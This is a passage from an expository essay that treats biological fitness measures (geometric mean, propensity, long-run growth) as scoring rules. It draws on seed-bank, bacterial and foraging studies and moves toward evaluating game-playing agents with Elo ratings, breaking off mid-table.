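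Comparing species gives a second test. The University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory has followed the annual plants on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson for decades. According to the laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, species whose success varies more with rainfall keep more of their seeds dormant. The geometric mean predicts this pattern, but other cautious rules could too.

Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable made a more precise test in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014). They used long-term records of 12 Sonoran species to calculate the best germination fraction for each, and compared it with the observed fraction. The predictions matched only when their models included competition between plants, which Cohen's model ignores.

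Crowding reduces what a seed gains by germinating. If it cut the yield in our example from 5 seeds to 3, the best fraction to germinate would fall from 3/8 to 1/4. With crowding, the yield depends on how many other seeds germinate, so a plant's best fraction depends on what the other plants do.

Competition also changes what we have to calculate. If crowding keeps a population within limits, any type that lasts has a long-run growth factor of 1, whatever its germination fraction, so we can't use that number to rank the types. Biologists instead look for an *evolutionarily stable* fraction, meaning that when most plants use it, no rare type with a different fraction can grow faster. The rare type's long-run growth factor is still a geometric mean, but it depends on the type's competitors.

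The simpler models left out competition, which affects every plant's yield, so their failure isn't evidence against the geometric mean. For the same reason, the success of the other models supports the geometric mean only in combination with their description of competition.

Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, got a much less favourable result with *Clarkia xantiana*, a Californian annual. They used 15 years of records from 20 populations and three years of germination experiments. Delayed germination raised long-term growth in only 7 populations. The germination fractions that would maximize long-term growth were two to five times as high as the observed ones, and populations that faced more risk did not keep more seeds dormant.

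This is a serious problem for the claim that bet-hedging explains dormancy in annual plants generally. The model ignored competition, and including it might lower the predicted fractions, as it did in our example. Testing this would require measuring how much crowding reduces yields in these populations. It's also unclear why competition would hide the expected difference between safer and riskier places.

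*Bet hedging via intermediate hatching fractions* (García-Roger and Carmona, 2025) studies rotifers, tiny aquatic animals whose eggs can lie dormant. It compares the fraction of eggs that hatch with how much reproductive success varies in different habitats, much as the Desert Laboratory did for plants. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes research by William Cuello, Sebastian Schreiber and colleagues on how changing rainfall affects the best germination strategy. In our example, if good years fell from 50 to 40 percent, the best fraction would drop from 3/8 to 1/4, and a plant that kept the old fraction would germinate too many seeds.

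### Evolving bet-hedging in the laboratory

In one laboratory experiment, researchers let the mould *Neurospora crassa* evolve under five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad years occurred. The fraction of dormant spores rose in some populations and fell in others, and ended up proportional to the frequency of bad years. The experiment tests Cohen's model better than the mere existence of dormancy does, because it shows how the fraction changes with the risk.

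Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, saw bet-hedging evolve from scratch in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They started 12 populations from the same ancestor and put each through 16 rounds of selection, alternating between still and shaken broth. In each round, they let the bacteria grow until some formed colonies that looked different from the one that had started the round. They then started the next round from a single cell of the new type. A type that kept its old appearance therefore scored zero, however fast it grew.

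At first, new mutants replaced the old type in every round. But in two of the 12 populations, a type evolved that switched at random between a form with opaque colonies and one with translucent colonies. Because it kept producing both forms, it survived the remaining seven rounds of the experiment. None of the control populations, in which the researchers always selected the ancestral appearance, evolved switching.

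*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists conditions that an experiment should meet to demonstrate bet-hedging. For example, the organisms should be genetically identical and able to switch back and forth between forms. Beaumont and colleagues checked this by growing populations from single cells twice in a row. Cells with and without an outer capsule appeared each time.

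They also tested why the switching type had survived. When they repeated the selection but ignored the new colonies it made by switching, other mutants drove it to extinction every time. This is strong evidence that it had survived because it switched, not because it grew faster than its rivals.

The switching type differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations, and the last, in a gene called *carB*, caused the switching. This mutation also made the bacteria grow faster than their immediate ancestor in still broth, which explains how they became common enough for the researchers to notice. In the original ancestor, the mutation caused switching but gave no growth advantage. When the researchers repeated one round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 started from the original one. So even if a score correctly favours a trait,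 the trait may not evolve until other mutations have made it possible.

Measured growth also depended on the opponent. The immediate ancestor did better than the switching type when the researchers compared each with the original ancestor, but it lost to the switching type in direct competition. A single growth score for each type, measured against a common opponent, would have predicted the wrong winner.

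The experiment doesn't show that selection generally favours random switching. Starting each round from a single cell removed the usual disadvantage of hedging, because the switching type no longer had to compete with faster-growing types that didn't switch. Beaumont and colleagues say those types would otherwise have eliminated it. They compare their procedure to an immune system that attacks forms of a microbe it has already encountered, so some pathogens may face similar conditions. But the researchers chose the rule for survival, and the bacteria's success under that rule doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

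### Scoring seeds for a purpose

Likewise, if the geometric mean perfectly predicted the germination fraction of every wild desert plant species, we would know which score to use to predict which traits spread, though that might not make it the right definition of fitness. But people who want seeds for different purposes could still have good reason to score them differently.

A farmer who irrigates her fields and buys new seed every spring has only good years and no use for dormant seeds, so she would score the type that always germinates at 5 and the 3/8 type at only 3/8 × 5 = 1.875. A conservation group that can sow a desert valley only once, and wants the plants to last, should prefer the 3/8 type. A company that sows thousands of valleys with independent weather and pools the harvest each year faces a private risk, so its stock of seed would grow 2.5-fold a year if every seed germinated,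 but only 1.56-fold with the 3/8 type.

All three could agree about how the plants evolved. The field studies would still help them by showing how often good years occur and how much crowding reduces yields. The conservation group in particular should test its seeds among the plants already growing in the valley, since a germination fraction that does well on empty ground may be too high on crowded ground.

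## Philosophical accounts of fitness as rival scoring rules

People often sum up natural selection as the survival of the fittest. But if the fittest organisms are simply those that leave the most offspring, the phrase explains nothing, because it means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Philosophers call this the *tautology problem*.

Counting offspring also rewards luck. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning. If the other goes on to have children, a count of offspring ranks that twin higher, even though the two were equally able to survive.

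### Fitness as a disposition

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that an organism's fitness is a *propensity*, a disposition to produce various results with various probabilities. *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Pence and Ramsey 2013) compares fitness to the sturdiness of a glass. Sturdiness explains why sturdy glasses tend to break less often than fragile ones, even if a particular sturdy glass breaks first. Fitter organisms likewise tend to leave more offspring, though a particular one may leave none. The twins had the same propensity, so they were equally fit.

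To compare organisms, we need to reduce these probabilities to a single number. Brandon used the expected number of offspring, which is expected utility with offspring in place of utility. A bird with an even chance of raising four chicks or none has a fitness of 2, however many it actually raises.

Pence and Ramsey distinguish the claim that fitness is a propensity from the claim that this average measures it. They argue that the best-known counterexamples count only against the second claim.

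### What the average leaves out

Beatty and Mills (by then publishing as Susan Finsen) raised one problem with their own account in 1989. Two organisms can have the same expected number of offspring but different prospects, because the results vary more for one than for the other.

*The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) shows this with four organisms. Two are type A and always leave 2 offspring each. The other two are type B, and a single coin toss decides whether they leave 1 each or 3 each. Both types have an expected total of 4 offspring. But A's share of the next generation is either 4/6 or 4/10, which averages 53.3 percent, so B's averages 46.7 percent. The expected shares differ despite the equal expected numbers because when B leaves more offspring, the total used to calculate its share also grows.

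Adding variance to the formula doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Unity of Fitness* (Abrams 2009) gives two types with the same mean, variance and skew (how lopsided the results are).

| Offspring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.930 |
| Second type | 5% | 0 | 90% | 0 | 5% | 3 | 0.4 | 2.913 |

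The second type has rarer but more extreme results, so it grows slightly more slowly if all members of a type share the same luck.

Another problem is that some differences appear only in later generations. Pence and Ramsey describe a mutation in fruit flies that doesn't change how many offspring a fly has but makes all of them sterile. Counting grandchildren would catch this mutation, but some mutations in other species cause sterility only after dozens of generations.

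Sober's example is the sex ratio. Suppose two mothers have 10 offspring each, but one has 5 sons and 5 daughters and the other has 10 daughters. Suppose also that their offspring's generation contains 100 males and 300 females, and that every female has 4 offspring. The females have 1,200 offspring, so each male fathers 12 on average. The first mother can expect 5 × 12 + 5 × 4 = 80 grandchildren, and the second 10 × 4 = 40. If females were scarce instead, the second mother could expect more grandchildren than the first. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained the evolution of sex ratios this way in 1930.

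The timing of reproduction also matters. Suppose early breeders have two offspring at age 5 and then die, while late breeders do the same at age 10. Both score 2, but after 50 years an early breeder has 1,024 living descendants and a late breeder has 32.

We can't fix this by always giving extra credit for breeding early. If every two adults left only one offspring between them, 1,024 early breeders would dwindle to one in 50 years, and 1,024 late breeders to 32. Abrams discusses a similar point by André Ariew and Richard Lewontin, who argued that when generations overlap, a type's long-term success can depend on whether the population is growing or shrinking.

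### Replacements for expected offspring

Brandon himself responded in 1990 by subtracting a correction for variance from the expected number of offspring. He didn't specify the correction, because he thought it would differ between kinds of population. Pence and Ramsey object that this leaves us with an endless list of formulas instead of an account of fitness, and that we would need further corrections for grandchildren and timing. Anyone who used Brandon's measure to score agents would also need an independent reason for choosing a particular correction, as they would for choosing the thresholds in lexical rules.

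Abrams thinks one definition can cover all these cases if we specify the period. On his account, one type is fitter than another over a given period if its share of the population is more likely than the other's to grow by the larger percentage.

Suppose our agents A, B and C are types of organism that share each year's weather, and each type's result is the factor by which it multiplies that year. A always multiplies by 5, while C multiplies by 6 in three years out of four and otherwise dies out. Over one year, C outgrows A with probability 3/4, so C is fitter. That probability falls to 9/16 over two years and to 27/64, or about 42 percent, over three years, at which point A is fitter.

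Abrams accepts that the answer changes with the period, since what happens in one year and in three are different things to explain. But his definition resembles pairwise majority and can produce the same cycles. If F, G and H are types that share a year's weather, and their results are growth factors, each is less fit over that year than one of the others, so none is the fittest.

The biologist William Cooper proposed in 1984 that we score organisms by expected time to extinction. Abrams objects that a tiny chance of lasting an enormous time can dominate this score. Suppose one type is certain to last 100,000 years, and another lasts one year, except for a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a trillion. The second type's expected time to extinction is about a million years, so it ranks higher, even though the first is almost certain to outlast it. Pence and Ramsey add that we can't work backwards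 from this score to the growth rates that biologists normally use.

Their own proposal uses all the future descendants an organism might have. Let ω stand for one possible history of its descendants, and let φ(ω, t) be the number alive at time *t* in that history. Fitness is then

F = exp( lim (1/t) · Σ Pr(ω) · ln φ(ω, t) ), as t → ∞.

That is, we take the logarithm of the number of descendants in each possible history, average these logarithms by probability, and divide by the time elapsed. We then see what value this approaches as time goes on, and convert it from a logarithm back to a growth factor. (Pence and Ramsey write the sum as an integral, because there are infinitely many histories.)

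Because the formula uses time instead of generations, it gives early breeders about 1.15 a year and late breeders about 1.07. It gives the fly with sterile offspring a score of zero. Over a single generation, it reduces to the geometric mean, and if the results also vary little, it is close to Brandon's average.

Brandon objected to long-term measures of fitness because selection works one generation at a time and has no foresight. Pence and Ramsey answer that uranium's half-life also describes what happens over a very long time, although each atom decays in the present. Abrams explains that long-term measures are compatible with selection in each generation because the probabilities for one generation imply the probabilities for many. For example, C's one-in-four chance of dying out in any year implies a 58 percent chance of dying out within three years.

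Extinction is a more serious problem, because any chance of having no descendants makes the score zero, as it does with the geometric mean. Pence and Ramsey compare two organisms whose descendants reproduce with the same probabilities as they do. One always leaves 1 offspring, and the other leaves 0 or 2 with equal probability. The formula correctly ranks the first higher, because the second's line will almost certainly die out. But an organism with a 99 percent chance of 10 offspring and a 1 percent chance of none also scores zero, even though its line has about a 99 percent chance of lasting forever if its descendants independently have the same chances.

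Pence and Ramsey accept that the formula requires an unrealistic assumption about extinction. One remedy they mention is to count a population as extinct when its size falls below some small number. This may work for a large population modeled as a continuous quantity, but an individual organism can die without offspring. They also leave crowding and chaotic changes in population size to more complicated models.

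The proposals give different rankings of our three types.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected offspring | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | B, A, C |
| Abrams, one or two years | | | | C, A, B |
| Abrams, three years | | | | A, B, C |
| Expected time to extinction | never | never | 4 years | A and B tie, then C |
| Pence and Ramsey | 5 | 2.14 | 0 | A, B, C |

Abrams's definition gives no scores, only comparisons. He doubts that any single number could answer every question about how a population changes.

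### Does population size belong in the score?

For private risk, Gillespie's formula subtracts variance/N from the mean, where N is the population size. Sober thinks this creates a problem for the propensity account. To show why, he imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two always have two calves, and the other two each independently have one or three with equal probability.

Both types have an expected total of four calves, but the coin-tossers' expected share of the next generation is only 48.3 percent, down from 50. If there were a hundred steady cows instead of two, the coin-tossers' share would fall only from 1.961 to 1.956 percent. So their disadvantage depends on how many cows there are, even though that number doesn't affect how many calves any cow has.

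Sober concludes that fitness is not always a propensity of the organism. A coin's chance of landing heads depends on the coin and on how someone tosses it. If we subtract from that chance a quantity that depends on the number of other coins, the result no longer describes the coin.

The philosophers known as *statisticalists*, among them Ariew, Denis Walsh and Mohan Matthen, go further and deny that fitness causes evolution. They think fitness summarises births and deaths, much as a batting average summarises hits without causing any of them. One of their arguments is that population size can affect whether a trait becomes more common, although it isn't a causal property of any individual.

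*Much Ado about 'N'othing*, a paper forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, replies that this argument confuses numbers with shares. Suppose a jar holds 90 pennies and 10 dimes, and we add one of each every day. After 80 days, the dimes have risen from 10 percent of the coins to 35 percent, even though we have added as many pennies as dimes. The dimes gained share only because there were fewer to begin with. In the same way, the coin-tossing cows can expect four calves however many other cows there are, and only their share depends on N.

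This is a good reply to the argument from population size. Sober notes that his argument assumes fitness should predict shares, and that it would fail if fitness only had to predict expected numbers. So the two sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about what we should use the word "fitness" for.

The paper acknowledges that rarity can also have real effects. Birds learn to spot the common colour forms of some salamanders and eat disproportionately many of them. A rare form then gains because more of its members survive, which is not how the dimes gained share.

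The paper is less convincing when it argues that variance doesn't matter either. It rejects as unfair a comparison between a type that always multiplies by 2 and one that multiplies by 1 or 3, because growth multiplies and the second type has a lower geometric mean. It instead compares the first type with one that multiplies by 1 or 4, which grows just as fast. But the geometric mean measures long-run growth, so holding it fixed guarantees that long-run growth won't change. Someone who knows only that two types have the same arithmetic mean still needs to know how much their results vary to compare their long-run growth.

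Shared risk is also a problem for the propensity account. Individuals with the same chances can belong to types that grow at different rates, depending on how much of the risk their members share. These rates measure growth in a type's numbers, not in its share of the population, so the reply about coins doesn't help. A defender could say that an organism's propensity includes how it would fare in each kind of year. That seems reasonable, but it requires more information than Brandon's average, which uses only the organism's chances of leaving each number of offspring.

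Suárez (2022) argues in *The complex nexus of evolutionary fitness* that philosophers writing on fitness have sometimes confused propensities, probabilities and frequencies. In the case of the twins, the frequencies are the numbers of children they actually had. The probabilities are numbers in a model of how such organisms fare, and the propensity is the physical disposition those numbers represent. If we distinguish the three, we can agree with the statisticalists that a number in a model causes nothing and still think that the disposition is a cause.

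### The arithmetic mean of what?

In "The arithmetic mean of what?" (2022), Takacs and Bourrat criticised philosophers who treat the geometric mean as the standard definition of fitness. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms, so the same score can be described as either kind of mean. They also argued that the geometric mean assumes separate generations, which many species don't have. They preferred *r*, the rate at which a population grows in continuous time, as a more general measure.

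*On geometric mean fitness*, which replies to them, accepts the point about logarithms but rejects *r* as the general measure. In a changing environment, *r* is the logarithm of the average growth factor. Which type takes over depends instead on the *long-run growth rate*, *s*, which is the average of the growth factors' logarithms. The two types from Robson's problem show the difference.

| Type | Yearly growth factor | *r* | *s* |
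|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-risk | 9 or 1 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Private-risk | 4.75 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The shared-risk type has the higher *r*, but the private-risk type takes over. Biologists can also calculate *s* in continuous time, for species with overlapping generations. The geometric mean is therefore a special case of *s*, not of *r*.

Even in a constant environment, *r* isn't always the right measure. The reply cites work by Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann, who compared *r* with the expected number of offspring over a lifetime. They found that which of the two predicts the outcome depends on how crowding limits the population.

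Suppose that on uncrowded ground, early breeders each leave 2 offspring at age 5, and late breeders each leave 3 at age 10. Late breeders have more offspring, but the population of early breeders grows faster, by about 15 percent a year compared with 12.

If crowding kills only newborns, the late breeders win. A population of early breeders stops growing when half its newborns die, and a late breeder in that population would leave 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 surviving offspring on average, so its type spreads. If crowding instead adds the same risk of death in every year of life, the early breeders win. Their population stops growing when half of them die before age 5. Only a quarter then survive to age 10, so a late breeder would leave 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 offspring on average, and its type can't spread. An early breeder in a population of late breeders that has stopped growing would leave about 1.15, so its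 type would spread.

The reply concludes that no measure is correct in every case. Biologists usually justify a measure by showing that the type with the highest score is evolutionarily stable, so that rare types can't displace it. Which measure passes this test depends on the model, and the reply suggests that evolutionary theory is a patchwork of models that share no single definition of fitness. This casts doubt on Pence and Ramsey's search for a fully general formula. It is easier to reconcile with Abrams's view that fitness depends on what we want to explain.

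### From organisms to agents

Scriven's twins have a counterpart in testing. Suppose two agents each pass any given test with probability 0.9, and each takes 20 tests. They will pass different numbers of tests about 79 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants to predict how the agents will do in future should treat these numbers as evidence of their dispositions, and shouldn't rank one agent above the other because of a small difference. Greene's success-first test of decision theories likewise uses hypothetical repeated trials, so that one lucky outcome doesn't determine the result.

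The tautology problem can return here. If an agent's score is just its number of wins, we can't explain those wins by its high score. We could explain them by a trait that makes the agent likely to win, such as planning further ahead than its rivals.

Evaluators also need to say what they are averaging. Suppose one agent earns 10 per task and takes two hours, while another earns 6 and takes one hour. The first earns more per task, but the second earns 6 an hour and the first only 5. The same problem arises with early and late breeders. Market share can also mislead in the same way as population share, because a new firm with few customers can gain share quickly while adding no more customers than its largest rival.

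The way results accumulate should then determine which average to use. If B's results are yearly payments that it saves without interest, its average of 6 is the right guide to its savings after many years. If each result multiplies everything B owns, the geometric mean of 2.14 is a much better guide. Neither average is exact if B spends part of its money each year or can invest only a limited amount. We would then have to model those limits, as biologists model crowding.

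All these measures of fitness are about which types leave descendants or spread, but an evaluator may care about something else, as with the desert seeds. A weed may spread through a wheat field faster than the wheat and be fitter there by every measure in this section, but the farmer still wants wheat. The geneticist John Thoday tried to connect fitness to something an evaluator might care about. He wanted a definition of evolutionary progress, so he defined fitness as the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years. Sober points out that many people doubt that progress is a scientific concept, and that Thoday kept appealing to the good of the species, which can conflict with the good of its members.

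## Adaptation and the choice of test environments

Every measure of fitness scores an organism in some environment. Organisms also end up in environments their ancestors never encountered, such as farms, cities and laboratories, so an evaluator has to decide which environment to use.

Sober defines a trait as an adaptation for some task if it became common because it helped past organisms with that task, whether or not it helps now. Sea turtles dig nests with their front limbs, but their ancestors had those limbs long before any turtle dug a nest on a beach, so the limbs are not an adaptation for digging. Conversely, a hare's white coat is still an adaptation for hiding in snow if the snow stops falling, even though the coat now makes the hare easier to see.

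To explain why the white coat became common, we should score white hares on snow against hares with the other coats that existed at the time. If we want to predict how white hares will do next winter, we should score them on whatever ground they'll be living on then.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and in this toy they are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Someone who knew only the scores might expect green balls to reach the bottom of any such toy, and would be wrong as soon as someone made a large green ball.

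### A forager that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A

Rational preferences are supposed to be transitive and to satisfy the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that someone who picks A over B shouldn't switch to B because a third option has appeared. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can violate both principles while gaining food as fast as possible.

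In their model, foods appear and disappear with certain probabilities. We can see how it works in a simpler case with fixed times. Suppose a forager walks for five minutes between sites, and each site has two of the following foods, one item of each. The forager eats one item at a time, and other animals take whatever it leaves too long.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes it stays if uneaten |
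|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 18 | 6 | 3 |

At a site with A and B, the forager should start with A, because B will still be there four minutes later. If it started with B, it would lose A. At a site with B and C, it should start with B, which takes only two minutes, and then eat C. At a site with A and C, it can have only one of them, and it should choose C, which gives 10 more units of energy for two more minutes of eating. So it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

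If the three kinds of site are equally common, the forager gets 56 units from three sites in 35 minutes, or 1.6 a minute, and no strategy does better. The best fixed ranking (B, then C, then A) earns about 1.55 a minute.

Now suppose it finds all three foods together. Starting with A would give it A and B, for 14 units in six minutes. Starting with B gives it B and C, for 24 units in eight minutes, so it starts with B. An observer who recorded only the first item would see the forager switch from A to B when C was added, even though it didn't take C first either time.

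In a laboratory, an experimenter might offer the same pairs five minutes apart and remove the unchosen item as soon as the animal chooses. A forager that starts with A can then no longer go back for the B it left, so the cycle has no advantage.

| Rule | Energy per minute at natural sites | Energy per minute in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Always B, then C, then A | 1.55 | 1.20 |
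| Always C, then B, then A | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The forager with the cycle ranks first at natural sites and last in the laboratory. Both columns are correct and use the same scoring rule, the long-run average, but the two environments differ in whether uneaten food stays.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News (*Why 'irrational' choices can be rational*, 2014) that these results were not anomalous, because the animals really have more than three options. In our example, the options are whole meals. We can value each meal by its energy minus 1.6 for every minute it takes, since the forager could gain 1.6 per minute by moving on.

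| Meal | Value |
|---|---|
| B, then C | 11.2 |
| C alone | 8.4 |
| A, then B | 4.4 |
| B alone | 2.8 |
| A alone | 1.6 |

The forager always chooses the highest meal on this list that it can get, so its preferences among meals are transitive. Defenders of expected utility redescribed Allais's choices in a similar way, but this redescription is easier to accept because anyone can see whether the forager gets a second item, while regret is hard to observe.

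Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues make the more general point, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, including a one-off choice between rules for a whole lifetime. The axioms don't require each choice within a long series to look consistent by itself. People face similar problems, and the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a small developer who renovates one house at a time. Which of two houses she should buy can depend on a third, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

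An option can also matter without being used. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) found in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that fitness-maximising animals can violate transitivity because some options protect them against a run of bad luck. For example, a well-fed animal may avoid a feeding place that has plenty of food but many predators, and go there only if it starts to starve. If that place disappears, the animal may have to take more risks now to keep its reserves up, and so choose differently between two other places.

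### Scoring a day or a month

Breaking a long problem into separate tests can reverse a ranking even when nobody's preferences form a cycle. Fawcett and colleagues describe a model in which an animal must survive for some number of days before it can breed, and can't tell how many predators are around.

Suppose predators are either common or rare, with equal probability. A cautious animal survives a day with probability 0.80 when they are common and 0.95 when they are rare. For a bold animal, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.99. The cautious animal does worse when predators are rare because it eats less when it hides.

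| | One day | 30 days, predators vary independently each day | 30 days, predators stay common or stay rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 87.5% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Bold | 84.5% | 0.6% | 37.0% |

If predators stay common for the whole month, almost every animal dies, whatever it does. Behaviour makes a large difference only when predators are rare, so selection favours animals that act as if predators were always rare. An evaluator who tested these animals one day at a time would wrongly call the bold ones too optimistic. Testing them on more randomly chosen days wouldn't correct the mistake, because selection favours boldness when predators stay rare or common from one day to the next, and a random sample of days doesn't preserve that pattern.

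### Are real animals like this?

These models show that choices that look irrational can be optimal, but not that any particular animal's choices are. According to Nature News, honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds have all violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives in experiments. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who saw the same violation in a slime mould, says that foraging animals rarely encounter all their options at once. They usually have to decide whether to eat something or keep looking, so a choice between two dishes may be an unfamiliar problem.

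Inconsistent choices might instead be a side effect of how an animal's senses work, with no benefit in any environment. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* reports that worms preferred one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The paper traces such behaviour to the way individual neurons respond, although a mechanism in the neurons doesn't rule out a benefit. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies, by contrast, rank females transitively and have more offspring as a result.

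Appeals to past environments can also become excuses, because we can invent an environment in which almost any behaviour would have been best, just as we can design a problem to make any given decision theory lose. An evaluator who was free to pick the environment after seeing the behaviour could give every agent full marks. We therefore need independent evidence about the past environment, or a prediction that could turn out false. Fawcett and colleagues suggest, for instance, that some of these biases should be stronger in animals that live on fruit or nectar, which come and go, than in animals that graze on grass. They also propose letting flies or worms evolve under different patterns of environmental change to see which biases appear.

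### Okasha and Birch on organisms as agents

To call the forager's choices optimal, we had to give it a goal, in this case gaining energy quickly. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks when biologists are entitled to do this. The philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses Okasha's answer in a review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*.

Okasha thinks we can usefully treat something as an agent if it has adaptations that all seem to serve one purpose. An organism's adaptations generally serve its reproduction, or that of its relatives, and a gene's adaptations serve to get it copied. Most groups of animals don't qualify as agents because their members compete with one another, but some insect colonies may qualify. Natural selection doesn't qualify either, since it has no goal and doesn't reliably maximise anything except under restrictive assumptions.

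Birch objects that this would make a watch an agent. Its parts work together for a single purpose, but nobody explains a watch by supposing that it chooses to tell the time. He thinks organisms and genes need different justifications. A flexible organism has a range of things it could do, so it faces something like a choice, and evolution supplies a standard for judging what it does. Biologists sometimes imagine a position on the genome deciding which version of a gene to adopt, but genes face nothing like a choice, and this is a convenient fiction for describing how some versions replace others in a population.

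We can score seeds and watches whether or not they are agents, but Birch's point matters when we want to say that an agent should have acted differently. We can say that of the forager if it could have started with B, but it makes little sense to say it of a seed that sprouts whenever it gets wet.

The choice of agent also affects the choice of environment. In Robson's problem, selection favours organisms that take the lottery with private risk, even though the other lottery stochastically dominates it. Birch sees this as a conflict of interest between the organism and its genes. He compares the gene to an investor who fears a national crisis and persuades several companies to move abroad. The move is costly and risky for each company, but it protects the investor from losing everything at once.

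The choice is bad if we score the organism, whose environment is one lifetime with one coin toss, but successful if we score the gene, whose environment includes everything that happens to all its carriers over many years. Okasha regards the organism's preference as truly irrational. Birch's description explains why selection produces that preference anyway, but it doesn't give the organism a reason to have it.

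Okasha also shows that a mixture of shared and private risk can, in a model, lead a population to make Allais's choices. For this to explain real choices, animals would need to be able to tell the two kinds of risk apart. Birch mentions a suggestion by Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson that people do this partly by whether they can control the risk. We worry more about epidemics and plane crashes, which we can't control, than about driving and diet, which we partly can. If uncontrolled dangers usually struck whole groups in the past, selection might have favoured this habit. Birch says the idea needs experiments, and Okasha takes no position on it.

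### Executing adaptations

If the suggestion is right, a nervous flyer has inherited a rule that once helped a whole lineage survive, and follows it in a situation where it may do no good. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe organisms in general this way, as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection kept the rules that helped our ancestors reproduce, and we follow those rules whether or not they still have that effect. A taste for sugar was useful when the main source was ripe fruit, but people still have it in supermarkets, where following it can make them ill.

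The tendency to see streaks may be another case. Basketball fans often believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, and gamblers have similar beliefs about luck. Fawcett and colleagues review experiments suggesting that people expect successes to come in clusters, as food often does in nature. This expectation helps a forager who has found one berry and should search nearby, but it misleads a roulette player because each spin is independent of the last.

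Organisms can still do well in new environments, because some of their adaptations are abilities to learn. Suppose one forager follows the cycle of A, B and C by rote, while another learns how long each food stays and works out what to eat first. At natural sites they make the same choices and get 1.6 a minute. In the laboratory, the rote forager gets 1.19, while the learner gets 1.45 once it notices that uneaten food disappears immediately.

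The learner and the rote forager do equally well at natural sites, so selection there can't favour the learner. If learning uses any energy, selection favours the rote forager. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), by Houston, McNamara and Steer, makes the same general point: several rules can perform well where they evolved, and some of them can perform very badly somewhere new.

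A high score in the environment where an agent was selected doesn't by itself predict a high score elsewhere. We also need to know what the agent's rule responds to, and whether that still correlates with good results in the new environment. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* proposes looking for theorems about the goals, world models and other internal structure that agents will have if evolution, markets or machine-learning training selects them in some broad class of environments.

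An experiment would be enough for the two foragers. We could leave the uneaten food in place for one minute, then three, then five, and see whether each animal changes what it eats first. The rote forager would keep to its cycle, so we could work out its score for any delay. To predict the learner's score, we would also have to measure how many meals it takes to notice a change.

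## Scoring agents by simulated selection: Nash averaging and α-Rank

We could retest a forager on its own because the food doesn't depend on which other foragers we are testing. In chess, poker or an auction, each agent's environment consists of the other agents, so adding or removing one changes the test for the others.

Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each agent beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three average zero. Now a second agent that always plays rock joins them.

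| | vs. rock | vs. second rock | vs. paper | vs. scissors | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paper now ranks first and scissors last, although no agent plays any differently. A developer can add such clones by accident by entering several versions of one program. Cheating is also easy, because anyone can raise an agent's average by entering more copies of an agent it beats.

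### Elo and cycles

The Elo system from chess gives each player a single rating, *r*. The predicted chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)),

so a player who is 100 points ahead should win about 64 percent of the time. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser drops the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. The ratings therefore depend on how much each player wins, but not on whom it beats.

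Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts an even chance for each match between them, even though the results are certain. If we add a second rock and every pair plays equally often, paper's rating rises until Elo gives it a 74 percent chance of beating scissors, which it always loses to.

Real programs form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs, including Zen and several versions of AlphaGo. One version relied on a value network, which judges positions, and another on a policy network, which suggests moves.

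| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
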